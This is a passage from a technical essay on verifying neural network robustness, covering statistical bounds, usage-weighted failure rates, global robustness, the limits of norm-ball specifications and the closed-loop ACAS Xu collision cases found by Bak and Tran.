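The bound improves slowly. With n successes out of n, the share that may still fail is about 3/n, so 1,000 successes give a lower bound of 99.7 per cent. Showing a failure rate below one in a million requires about 3 million successes. Any failure weakens the result, and 95 successes out of 100 give a lower bound of only about 90 per cent.

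The same arithmetic applies to ordinary testing, where 100 correct answers out of 100 support an accuracy of at least 97 per cent. The proof makes each success stronger by showing that the network is right throughout a ball, not only at its centre. It does not make the sample larger, because each ball still counts as one random draw even though it contains infinitely many inputs.

The conclusion also requires the engineer to draw the inputs independently, exclude any used to train or tune the network, and fix the radius in advance. A query on which the verifier runs out of time counts as a failure. Many experiments first discard the inputs that the network misclassifies, so their results apply only to inputs that it classifies correctly.

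Above all, future inputs must come from the same distribution as the sample. If a car company samples only daytime photographs but a tenth of those in use are taken at night, it can't conclude anything about that tenth from the result. In the worst case, all the night photographs fail and the overall share that pass drops to 0.9 × 0.97, or 87 per cent.

A single radius does not fully describe a network's robustness, because some inputs are much more robust than others. Each input has a largest radius at which the network remains robust, and the robustness distribution describes how this radius varies across inputs. It can be drawn as a curve that shows, for each radius, the share of inputs that are robust up to at least that radius. One network might be robust at 90 per cent of inputs for a radius of 0.01 but at only 20 per cent for 0.05, while the figures for another are 80 and 60 per cent.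 Which network is better depends on how large the changes to its inputs will be, and an average radius would hide this.

The curve can be estimated from the same kind of sample. A standard result in statistics limits the error at all radii at once. With 95 per cent confidence, a curve from 100 random inputs is off by at most about 14 percentage points at any radius, and one from 1,000 inputs by at most about 4. This assumes that the verifier finds each input's largest radius exactly. If it can prove only a smaller radius, the estimated curve is too low, which errs on the safe side.

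Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that nobody has a formal description of the "relevant" balls, so researchers use the balls around inputs in a test set instead. They consider this a practical way to compare networks, but one that gives no guarantee for balls outside the set. Larger samples need faster verification, and their tool saves time by checking similar balls together. It analyses each ball separately through the first layers, then analyses the group as a whole. If the joint proof fails, the tool removes a suspect ball and continues with the rest. This made the analysis 2.3 times as fast on average, and in the best case cut it from 24 hours to 6.

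### Weighting failures by use

An alternative to sampling the whole input space at random is to divide it into parts, estimate how often the network fails in each, and weight these estimates by how often inputs from each part occur. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed this idea for classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. The weights come from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system will receive in use.

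They call the parts cells. If wᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from that cell, the overall probability of misclassifying the next input is

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

Suppose there are only three cells.

| Cell | Probability of the cell | Failure rate in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
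| Less common | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00090 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00500 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00599 |

The rarest cell accounts for 83 per cent of the total. Eliminating every failure in the common cell would lower the total by less than 2 per cent, so more proofs there would hardly matter. A test set of 100 random inputs has about a 37 per cent chance of containing nothing from the rare cell. The weights matter as much as the failure rates. If the rare cell has a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, and the common cell 0.89, the total rises to about 0.011.

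In practice, each cell has to be small enough for one label to be correct throughout. Zhao and colleagues rely on earlier work on image datasets, which found that images with different labels are at least some distance 2r apart, where r is about three to seven times the usual radius of a robustness ball. They estimate r from the available data and make the cells smaller than r. The same finding gives some support to the assumption that the true label is constant within a ball. The support is limited because the smallest distance between images with different labels can shrink but not grow as more data are added.

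Their main example is a classifier for points in a square, which they divide into 250 × 250 cells. To estimate the operational profile, they place a small smooth bump on each data point and add the bumps up. A cell that contains data takes its label from the data. If those labels conflict, they set the cell's failure rate to 1. If a cell is empty, they have the network label random points in it and treat the majority label as correct. They then estimate each labelled cell's failure rate by testing the network on random points in it.

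The cell failure rates are therefore statistical estimates, although Zhao and colleagues note that a verifier could supply cautious values instead. For instance, if a verifier proved the correct label for 80 per cent of a cell's volume, an engineer could count the other 20 per cent as failures. Either way, converting volume into probability depends on how inputs are distributed within the cell, which Zhao and colleagues assume is uniform.

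They applied the method to three sets of points in the plane and to two image collections.

| Dataset | Error on test set | Average failure rate of cells | Failure probability weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

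In the main example, the weighted figure is higher than the plain average because the errors cluster near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also common. An unweighted count of robust cells would have overstated robustness.

The gap between the weighted figure and the test error is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data come from the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test error directly estimates the same probability as the weighted figure, yet for the sparse points the test error is almost ten times as high. They attribute the difference to the robustness of these networks. The way empty cells are labelled may also contribute, because where the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority vote counts its answers as right. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is indeed largest for the sparse points and smallest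 for the dense ones.

The confidence bound for the paper's main example is also inconsistent with the reported variance. The paper reports an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5 per cent upper bound of 0.004899. With that variance, its own formula would give a bound of about 0.0088. The printed bound fits only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

Images have too many cells to evaluate them all. Dividing each of MNIST's 784 pixel values into 250 parts would give about 10¹⁸⁸⁰ cells. The researchers therefore used a second neural network to compress each image to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and evaluated only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported times per cell, that is roughly 20 and 43 hours of computing. They gave no confidence bounds for these two results. Leaving out improbable cells is also risky because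 most of the failures may occur in the rarest cell, as in the example with three cells.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to estimate an operational profile over thousands of pixels, and that training sets often give a distorted one because their makers deliberately balance the classes. Estimating the profile takes only unlabelled data, though, which a company can collect from earlier versions of a product. Finding the correct labels for empty cells and working out how natural variation distributes inputs inside a cell are also open problems. Zhao and colleagues also treat all the estimates as independent, which they admit is hard to justify.

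In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method to safety arguments for whole systems. They agree with earlier researchers that networks can very rarely be made robust to every perturbation of every input, and that practical applications accept some risk. It is then enough to show that the probability of failure is below a limit.

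This argument is convincing only where inputs arise by chance. An attacker who can steer inputs into the rare cell of the example can make the network fail half the time, so the overall failure rate of 0.6 per cent is irrelevant. Against an attacker, the engineer needs a statement about the worst case, which a proof can provide.

### Robustness for every pair of inputs

Global robustness removes the reference input altogether. In its simplest form, it would require any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to have the same label:

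for all x and x′ in the input domain with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, N(x) = N(x′).

No useful classifier can satisfy this property, because only a network that gives every input the same label does. If a network labels one image "pedestrian" and another "no pedestrian", we can change the first into the second in steps no larger than ε. The label must change at some step, and the images before and after that step violate the property. All the images in between belong to the domain if it is a box of pixel values, as it usually is.

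Researchers therefore weaken the property, for example by limiting the change in the network's scores instead of its label. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require that a given output score differ by at most δ whenever two inputs in the domain are at most ε apart (this δ is unrelated to the δ of activation patterns). The label may still change from one input to another, as long as the scores change gradually.

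If this holds for every score, it gives a guarantee for unseen inputs. Suppose the highest score for a new input leads the second highest by more than 2δ. A change of at most ε can lower the highest score by at most δ and raise any other score by at most δ, so the label stays the same. Running the network once and comparing the top two scores is enough to establish local robustness at that input. Inputs near a decision boundary have a smaller lead and get no guarantee.

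A local check fixes the reference input, so its output is known, but in a global check both inputs vary and the verifier has to compare two runs of the network. The standard method places two copies of the network side by side, with the same weights but separate inputs, and looks for the largest difference between their outputs. This doubles the size of the problem, so a network with 300 ReLUs becomes a problem with 600. The inputs also range over the whole domain instead of a small ball, which gives the verifier more cases to split.

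Bounding the two copies separately loses most of the information. For the earlier network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 1 and two inputs at most 0.1 apart, the interval bounds of 0 and 2 allow the two outputs to differ by 2. Tracking the differences between the copies gives a tighter bound. A ReLU never enlarges the difference between its two inputs, so each term changes by at most 0.1 and the output by at most 0.2. If the verifier also considers separately the cases where the second input is larger and where it is smaller, both terms must change in the same direction, and the bound falls to 0.1, compared with a true difference of 0.

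Fukuda and colleagues built their verifier, SABRE, on this kind of case split. It first runs an existing tool that follows differences through the network, then splits on whether the difference at a chosen neuron is positive or negative. They tested it on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours.

| Network | Neurons | Problems | Solved by the existing tool | Further problems solved by SABRE |
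|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 |

Together the two tools, both incomplete, solved 319 problems, or 39 per cent. On CIFAR-10, SABRE solved fewer problems than a version that splits on single neurons, which solved up to 31.

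The word "global" is misleading for the image networks in this table. Their input domain is a small box around one seed image, with a radius of at most 12/256 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The proof covers all pairs of inputs in that box, but unseen images outside it remain unverified. The researchers based the domain on the system's operating conditions only for collision avoidance, where the five inputs have a physical meaning.

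Another way to repair the property is to require a stable label only where the network is confident. An input whose confidence exceeds a threshold must keep its label throughout the surrounding ball, while inputs near a decision boundary are exempt if the network is unsure about them. If the threshold is so high that no input reaches it, the property holds vacuously. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that earlier verifiers for this property could handle at most tens of neurons, while local ones handle thousands. It presents a faster method that outperforms them. The reported limit is consistent with SABRE's experiments on thousands of neurons, since most of those problems concern small boxes and a different property.

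Engineers can also design the network so that a limit on its rate of change is easy to calculate. Such globally robust networks come with a certifier, a small program that checks for each output whether a perturbation of a given size could change the label. These checks cover every input the network will receive, but the certifier must be correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that earlier certifiers were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. Some relied on power iteration, which approximates how much a matrix can stretch its input. If the approximation is too low, the certifier can certify outputs that a small change to the input could flip. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved it correct.

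## From real changes in the input to mathematically simple ones

A local robustness proof usually covers only the small, independent pixel changes in a norm ball around a reference input. Before relying on the proof, an engineer needs to know how the ball relates to the changes the system will encounter.

### Why verifiers use norm balls

Norm balls are easy to give to a verifier and work for any dataset. They also let one human label cover infinitely many images, as long as the true label is constant in the ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this label propagation and traces it to an earlier paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They meant the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. The 2018 paper, which Goodfellow co-wrote, reports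 that the solutions did not seem to carry over.

The convenience depends on two assumptions, either of which can be false. One is that the changes that matter lie inside the ball, and the other is that no change inside it alters the right answer.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

Suppose dusk lowers many pixel values in a street photograph by 0.2. A person sees the same street, but the new image lies outside a ball of radius 0.1 around the original. Shifting an image by one pixel is also a large change in any of the usual norms for most images, as Gilmer and colleagues note, and it can move a handwritten digit far outside the ball. A larger radius does not fix this, because a ball large enough to contain the shifted image also contains images that no longer show the same thing.

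Gilmer and colleagues wrote about security when dozens of papers were proposing defences against small perturbations. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can get past a copyright filter by cropping the picture or adding a wide border, because viewers will put up with it.

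They also tried two such attacks on what was then the strongest defence for handwritten digits. Its designers had trained the network against perturbations of up to 0.3, and many researchers had failed to break it within that limit. The first attack changed only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright pixel. The digits remained easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. The second attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network, and half the time it found an error within six attempts.

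Experiments, not a proof, supported this defence. Even a proof for radius 0.3 would not have covered the altered images, because they lay far outside the ball.

### Changes of label inside the ball

The opposite failure can occur with a digit image that has white strokes (1) on a black background (0). At a radius of 0.4, an attacker can fade an unwanted stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4, which may be enough to turn a 3 into a 5. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey square, so no network could be robust at two images with different labels.

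Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for such inputs systematically in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer without changing the true label. They looked for images altered so that the true label changes but the network's answer stays the same, and called these invariance-based adversarial examples.

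Their program takes a test image and searches the training set for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moves the test image as far towards that neighbour as the radius permits. The researchers made 100 images this way for each radius. One of them also altered 50 random test images by hand in a pixel editor that kept the changes within the radius.

People have to judge whether the label has changed, so 40 volunteers each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the volunteers agreed on a label other than the original. The volunteers were almost unanimous on unaltered digits.

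| Radius | Method | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then ran the images for radius 0.4 through a certified network. Its designers had proved that, for 87 per cent of test images, it gives the correct label to every input within that radius of the image. The network gave 96 of the program's 100 images their original label, but it agreed with the volunteers on only 63 per cent. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12 per cent, which is about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

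The proof is valid, but the linking assumption that the true label is constant throughout the ball is false. If an image has a certificate and the ball also contains an altered version that people read as another digit, the certificate guarantees that the network misreads that version. If 87 per cent of test images have a certificate and 88 per cent have such an altered version, at least 75 per cent have both. The network can then be right throughout the ball for at most a quarter of the test set.

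Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST's training and test images contain only centred, upright digits with strong contrast, never half-faded ones with faint extra strokes. A network can therefore do well by relying on features that predict the digit only within the dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, even under perturbations of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a shape an 8.

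A better measure of distance might avoid both failures, but constructing one that is aligned with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task, which nobody could write down. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another. With such a distance, anyone could classify digits perfectly from one labelled example of each, by choosing the nearest.

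The experiments cover only MNIST, which the researchers chose because it was the one image dataset on which networks had become robust at large radii. For small colour photographs, they cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. The example radius in the last section, 8/255, is about a third of that.

### Counterexamples that are not errors

At smaller radii, the same false assumption causes false alarms, as it did for the perfect braking network at 10.5 m. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, presented at a workshop in October 2025, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues reported how often this happens. They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks, with radii of 0.03 and 0.05, and on three CIFAR-10 networks, with a radius of 0.03. For each counterexample, they asked whether a domain expert would accept the network's new label. An expert may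 accept more than one label, since a badly written digit can pass for either a 0 or a 6.

No expert could look at thousands of images, so a group of other neural networks classified them instead, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label counted as acceptable if roughly 30 per cent of the group chose it. By this standard, 6.9 per cent of the MNIST counterexamples and 1.95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 ones were false alarms. These headline figures match only the first network for each dataset. Pooling all the counts in the paper gives 5.7 per cent for MNIST and 3.4 per cent for CIFAR-10.

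Afzal and colleagues checked the group's results by eye for those first networks, at radius 0.03. On MNIST, the group had flagged 48 of 695 counterexamples as false alarms. The researchers agreed with 35 of these and found 44 more that the group had missed. The total of 79 is 11.4 per cent of the counterexamples (the paper gives 12.86 per cent, which does not match its counts). On CIFAR-10, the group found only 8 of 35 false alarms. Used in place of an expert, the group therefore missed more than half of the false alarms on each dataset, perhaps because networks trained on the same data make similar mistakes.

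The researchers also tried a weaker property, which allows the network to return any label that the group considers acceptable for the reference image. The results for the first MNIST network are below, with counterexamples judged by eye.

| Outcome | Standard property | Weaker property |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample, real error | 616 | 660 |
| Counterexample, false alarm | 79 | 22 |
| Proved | 294 | 307 |
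| Out of time | 4 | 4 |

False alarms fell by 57, but proofs rose by only 13. For most of the other images, the verifier found a real error elsewhere in the ball when it had to search past the doubtful one. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the standard property prevents verifiers from approving networks that experts would trust, but their figures support this for only about 1 per cent of the images. After a false alarm, the verifier still needs to search the rest of the ball before there is reason to trust the network.

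The weaker property has a drawback too. If the group of allowed labels for a reference image includes both 0 and 6, the network can satisfy the property while classifying any image in the ball as a 6, including images that are clearly a 0.

### Sets built from real changes

Instead of limiting how far each pixel may move, an engineer can describe a real change by a formula with a few unknowns and verify the network for all their values. Brightness and contrast are the easiest case. If xᵢ is the original value of pixel i, the altered value is

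x′ᵢ = a·xᵢ + b,

with, say, a between 0.8 and 1.2 and b between −0.1 and 0.1. The photograph is now a constant, and the verifier treats a and b as the inputs. The formula amounts to one extra linear layer in front of the network. Values above 1 or below 0 can be cut off with two ReLUs, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) equals z between 0 and 1 and stays at 0 or 1 outside that range.

This set includes large changes, since a white pixel can fall from 1 to 0.7. A norm ball that covered them would need a radius of 0.3, and at that radius people saw a different digit in a quarter of the hand-altered images. The formula covers the same lighting changes but doesn't allow new strokes. It applies the same rule to every pixel, which is inaccurate for shadows and glare.

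Fog needs one more ingredient. A common model mixes each pixel with the brightness A of the fog:

x′ᵢ = tᵢ·xᵢ + (1 − tᵢ)·A, where tᵢ = e^(−βdᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the distance to the object shown at pixel i, and β is the density of the fog. More distant objects fade more, and β is the only unknown for the whole image. Because the exponential is not linear, the verifier has to enclose it between simpler bounds or divide the range of β into short intervals. The proof holds only if the distances are correct and the fog is uniform. It does not cover drops on the lens or the glow of headlights.

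Rotation is harder because it moves the content from one pixel to another. A one-dimensional shift shows the difficulty. Take a row of three pixels with values 0, 1, 0, and move it to the right by a fraction s of a pixel. The row becomes

0, 1 − s, s.

As s runs from 0 to 1, the second and third pixels each take every value from 0 to 1. Their values always add up to 1, but separate bounds would allow both pixels to be white at once. This is the same looseness that interval bounds showed earlier, and splitting the range of s again reduces it. With ten equal intervals, each pixel varies by only 0.1 within an interval. A rotation mixes neighbouring pixels in a more complicated way, but the engineer can still cut the range of angles into short intervals, bound every pixel in each, and verify the resulting boxes one by one. If all the proofs succeed, they cover every angle in the range, including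 those between the angles a tester would have tried.

The number of boxes depends on the number of unknowns, not the number of pixels. Dividing the angle into a hundred intervals requires a hundred proofs, and adding horizontal and vertical shifts with a hundred intervals each raises this to a million. Checking each change separately takes less computation, but separate proofs for fog and rotation do not cover a rotated image in fog.

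Rotating an image in its plane models a camera rolling about its viewing axis. A camera that moves to one side captures surfaces that were hidden before, which can't be reproduced by rearranging the original pixels. Since a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, the engineer must also limit the angle so that the true label stays the same.

For changes without a usable formula, a second neural network can learn them from examples, such as photographs of the same street in clear weather and in snow. This generator g takes a photograph x and a short list of numbers z, and returns an altered photograph. The checked property becomes

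for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ r, N(g(x, z)) is the correct label.

The verifier treats g and N as a single, larger network. The perturbation set is again a norm ball, but it contains generator settings z instead of pixel values. Two linking assumptions replace the formula: every real change of the intended type must correspond to some z in the ball, and no z in the ball may alter the true label. An engineer can test the first assumption on pairs of photographs kept out of training by searching for a z that reproduces the second photograph from the first. The match will never be exact, and the result is a statistical estimate of coverage, with the usual limits of sampling. A generator trained without images of sleet probably won't produce it, and the omission won't be apparent from the proof.

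People can help check the second assumption and choose the radius of an ordinary norm ball. In the digit experiment, the volunteers' answers showed that a radius of 0.4 is clearly too large, and that 0.3 is too large for at least a quarter of the images. Finding a safe radius is harder, because failing to find a label-changing image does not prove that none exists. At 0.4 the program found one for 37 per cent of images and a patient human for 88 per cent, so a study that used only the program would have greatly underestimated the problem. The safe radius also differs from image to image, so a single value for the whole dataset has to be small enough for the most ambiguous digit.

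### Sentences and the points that represent them

Before a network can process a sentence, an embedding model must turn it into a list of numbers, and verifiers work on these numbers. Any small change to a photograph's pixel values gives another image, but most points near an embedded sentence do not correspond to any sentence. A proof can therefore cover a region that contains infinitely many points but hardly any sentences that a user might type.

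Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured this for two small classifiers meant as filters for a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other medical questions. An embedding turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the classifier receives. The proof concerns only the classifier, so it does not cover mistakes made by the embedding.

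The researchers placed a box around each training sentence of the relevant type, 3,400 for the identity filter and 989 for the medical one. They then automatically altered the sentences by adding typing errors, dropping or repeating words, and making similar changes. They measured the share of new sentences that fell inside any box, which they call generalisability. Verifiability is their term for the share of boxes for which the proof succeeds.

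| Filter | Boxes | Proved | Altered sentences inside a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Identity | Radius 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Identity | Fitted to altered sentences | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical | Radius 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical | Radius 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical | Fitted to rephrased sentences | 50.09% | 28.74% |

For the medical filter, almost all of the 989 small boxes were verified, but they contained only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences. Reporting only the verification rate would be badly misleading.

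Casadio and colleagues propose using fitted boxes instead. They alter or rephrase a sentence in several ways, embed all the versions, rotate the axes to fit the data more tightly, and draw the smallest box around the versions. For medical questions, these boxes have about 200 times the volume of the boxes with radius 0.05, but the verifier proves ten times as many of them because they extend in the directions real sentences vary. Using a complete verifier and training on the fitted boxes raised the proved share further, to 45 per cent for the identity filter and 82 per cent for the medical one.

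The 48 per cent figure counts new identity questions that fall in any of the boxes, including the many for which no proof succeeded, so the proofs cover a smaller share. The altered sentences also come from the same kinds of change used to fit the boxes, and real users may phrase things differently.

A box may also contain sentences that should have a different label. Casadio and colleagues used the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about identity. If both sentences lie in a proved box, the proof guarantees that the filter gives them the same label, so it misclassifies the second. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's versions of sentences from the identity dataset. One judged that 78 per cent had kept the right label and the other 70 per cent,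 and they often disagreed about which ones.

The third proposed measure, embedding error, is the share of boxes that contain at least one known sentence of the wrong type. A high value shows that the specification is faulty, but a value of zero is weaker evidence that it is correct, because the result depends on which sentences the researchers tried.

How much such an error matters depends on what the proved region represents. A harmless sentence inside a region of questions that the chatbot must not answer leads to a needless refusal. If the region represents safe questions, a dangerous one inside it could pass the filter, and the proved property would still hold.

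### Small-norm robustness as a minimum requirement

One can accept all this and still defend robustness within small norm balls as a minimum requirement, even though they don't cover changes such as fog. On this view, a network that changes its answer when a few pixels change imperceptibly is plainly defective. Albarghouthi appeals to the same intuition when he remarks that changing a few pixels of his photograph should not make a network classify him as a cupboard.

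The minimum works fairly well as a test. In visual checks at radius 0.03, 89 per cent of the MNIST counterexamples and 94 per cent of the CIFAR-10 ones exposed real errors. The exceptions show that even a small radius needs checking when the original image is ambiguous.

Training a network to meet the minimum, however, may do harm. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against perturbations of different sizes and tested them on the images that volunteers had given a new label. The larger the radius used in training, the less often the networks agreed with people. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than one with no such training, so training can improve a network inside a small ball while making it worse outside. At radius 0.3, an ordinary network recognised the new digit in 33 per cent of these images, and a network trained for that radius recognised it in none. Adding rotations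 and shifts to the training reduced the damage, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary one.

Defences may also reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Gilmer and colleagues list many that increased the ordinary error rate, and argue that such an increase should count as a loss of security unless there is evidence to the contrary. In a separate passage, Goodfellow disagrees with part of this. He thinks the right balance depends on how often attackers will be present, and that using ordinary test sets means assuming they never are. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a robustly trained network was preferable to an ordinary one only if attackers using small perturbations were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

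These results do not refute the minimum, since a network could in principle be robust in small balls and accurate everywhere else. But they show that training a network to obtain a certificate can make it worse in other ways. If engineers retrain a pedestrian detector for this purpose, they should compare the new version with the old on ordinary photographs, on photographs taken in fog and at dusk, and on images where a small change adds or removes a distant pedestrian.

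## From the network alone to the system it controls

The proofs described so far concern open-loop properties, which cover a single run of a network from one input to one output. Whether a car stops in time is a closed-loop property, because it depends on how the network, the car and the road affect one another over several seconds. Each braking command changes the car's speed and position, which changes the next image and therefore the next command. A network can satisfy every open-loop property its designers thought of and still be part of a system that crashes. The best-studied example is a system for keeping unmanned aircraft apart.

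### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu, the version of Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, advises an aircraft once a second whether to turn. The advice is "clear of conflict", which requires no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the best advice in precomputed tables. These take up more than 2 GB, which is too much for older aircraft computers, as Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the tables in about 3 MB.

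There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five options for the previous advice and nine ranges of time until the aircraft are no longer separated in altitude. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

These are the 300-ReLU networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex, and the ten properties they checked are still a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists 186 problems, covering four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each. One of the ten is that the network advises a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This rule is sensible and easy to express as limits on the inputs and a comparison of scores.

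The property does not imply that the aircraft avoid each other. Suppose two aircraft are approaching head-on, and the networks on one of them repeatedly advise weak turns in the order left, right, right, left. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees in one second, so the heading swings 1.5 degrees to the left, back to the middle, 1.5 degrees to the right and back again. At 700 ft/s, the aircraft never strays more than about 20 ft from its original line. The networks advise a turn every second, as the property requires, but the aircraft still collide.

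### Tracing collisions back to their start

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft carrying the system keeps its speed constant and follows all advice exactly and immediately. A system that works in practice should at least be safe under these conditions, so a collision in the model is a serious finding. A proof of safety would only be a first step towards showing that the system is safe in practice.

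A collision here means the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally while at the same altitude. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart, which is beyond the range of the networks.

Bak and Tran first add a step that rounds the networks' inputs. In their first attempt, it rounded positions to a grid of 500 ft, speeds to steps of 100 ft/s and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. The aircraft still move continuously, but the networks now have only a finite number of possible inputs. Running a network once shows what it does everywhere in a grid cell, so the method needs no bounds on ReLUs and works for networks of any size or type.

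They then worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 pieces according to position, speeds, heading, last advice and whether the relative altitude was changing. For each piece, the program does the following:

1. It calculates all the states from which the last advice would have led into this piece one second later. The calculation is exact, because the aircraft's motion during that second is a known turn.
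2. It runs the networks on the grid cells that overlap these states, and keeps only the cells where a network would really have given that advice.
3. It repeats both steps from the states that remain.

If no states remain, the system cannot reach this piece. If the search gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, it has found a path from an ordinary start to a collision.

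Such a path belongs to the rounded system, so Bak and Tran ran the original networks from the same starting point. If no collision occurred, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this process ends either with a proof for the rounded system or with a collision in the original one.

### The collisions it found

With the first grid, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying it on the original networks confirmed it. In one case, the aircraft with the system is flying at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The published starting positions imply that they would pass about 490 ft apart if neither turned. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and continues to advise turns, but the aircraft end up 309 ft apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or an explicit "do not turn" option might help. Throughout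 this encounter, the system would have satisfied a property requiring a prompt turn.

In another case, the system itself causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s, while the aircraft with the system flies at 114 ft/s and is already moving away from the intruder's path. On a straight course, the two would never come closer than about 4,260 ft, again calculated from the published starting state. After seven seconds, the system advises a right turn, and it keeps advising right turns for the rest of the encounter. These turns take the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the two end up 254 ft apart.

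This case also shows a weakness in a common way of evaluating such systems. Engineers simulate many encounters with and without the system and compare the number of collisions. A system can do very well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

A third case points to a specific design fault. After more than two minutes, the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle describing its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. At that moment the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and a collision follows a few seconds later. Bak and Tran regard the jump as a likely cause. The two angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, so a small ball around one does not contain the other. A proof of local robustness at either angle would therefore not reveal the problem.

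Random simulation finds such cases much less reliably. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same ideal conditions. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When their relative altitude was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million. Nearly all the collisions in level flight involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder (the paper's text reverses the two, but its figures are clear). The backward search also found collisions at quite different speeds.

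| Speed in a collision | All simulations | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, level flight | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |
| Fastest aircraft with the system, level flight | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Fastest aircraft with the system, changing relative altitude | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

### A proof for fast aircraft

Since many collisions involved a slow aircraft, Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast ones. They limited the aircraft with the system to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, let the intruder fly at any speed from 0 to 1,200 ft/s, and used a finer grid. This time the proof succeeded, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes.

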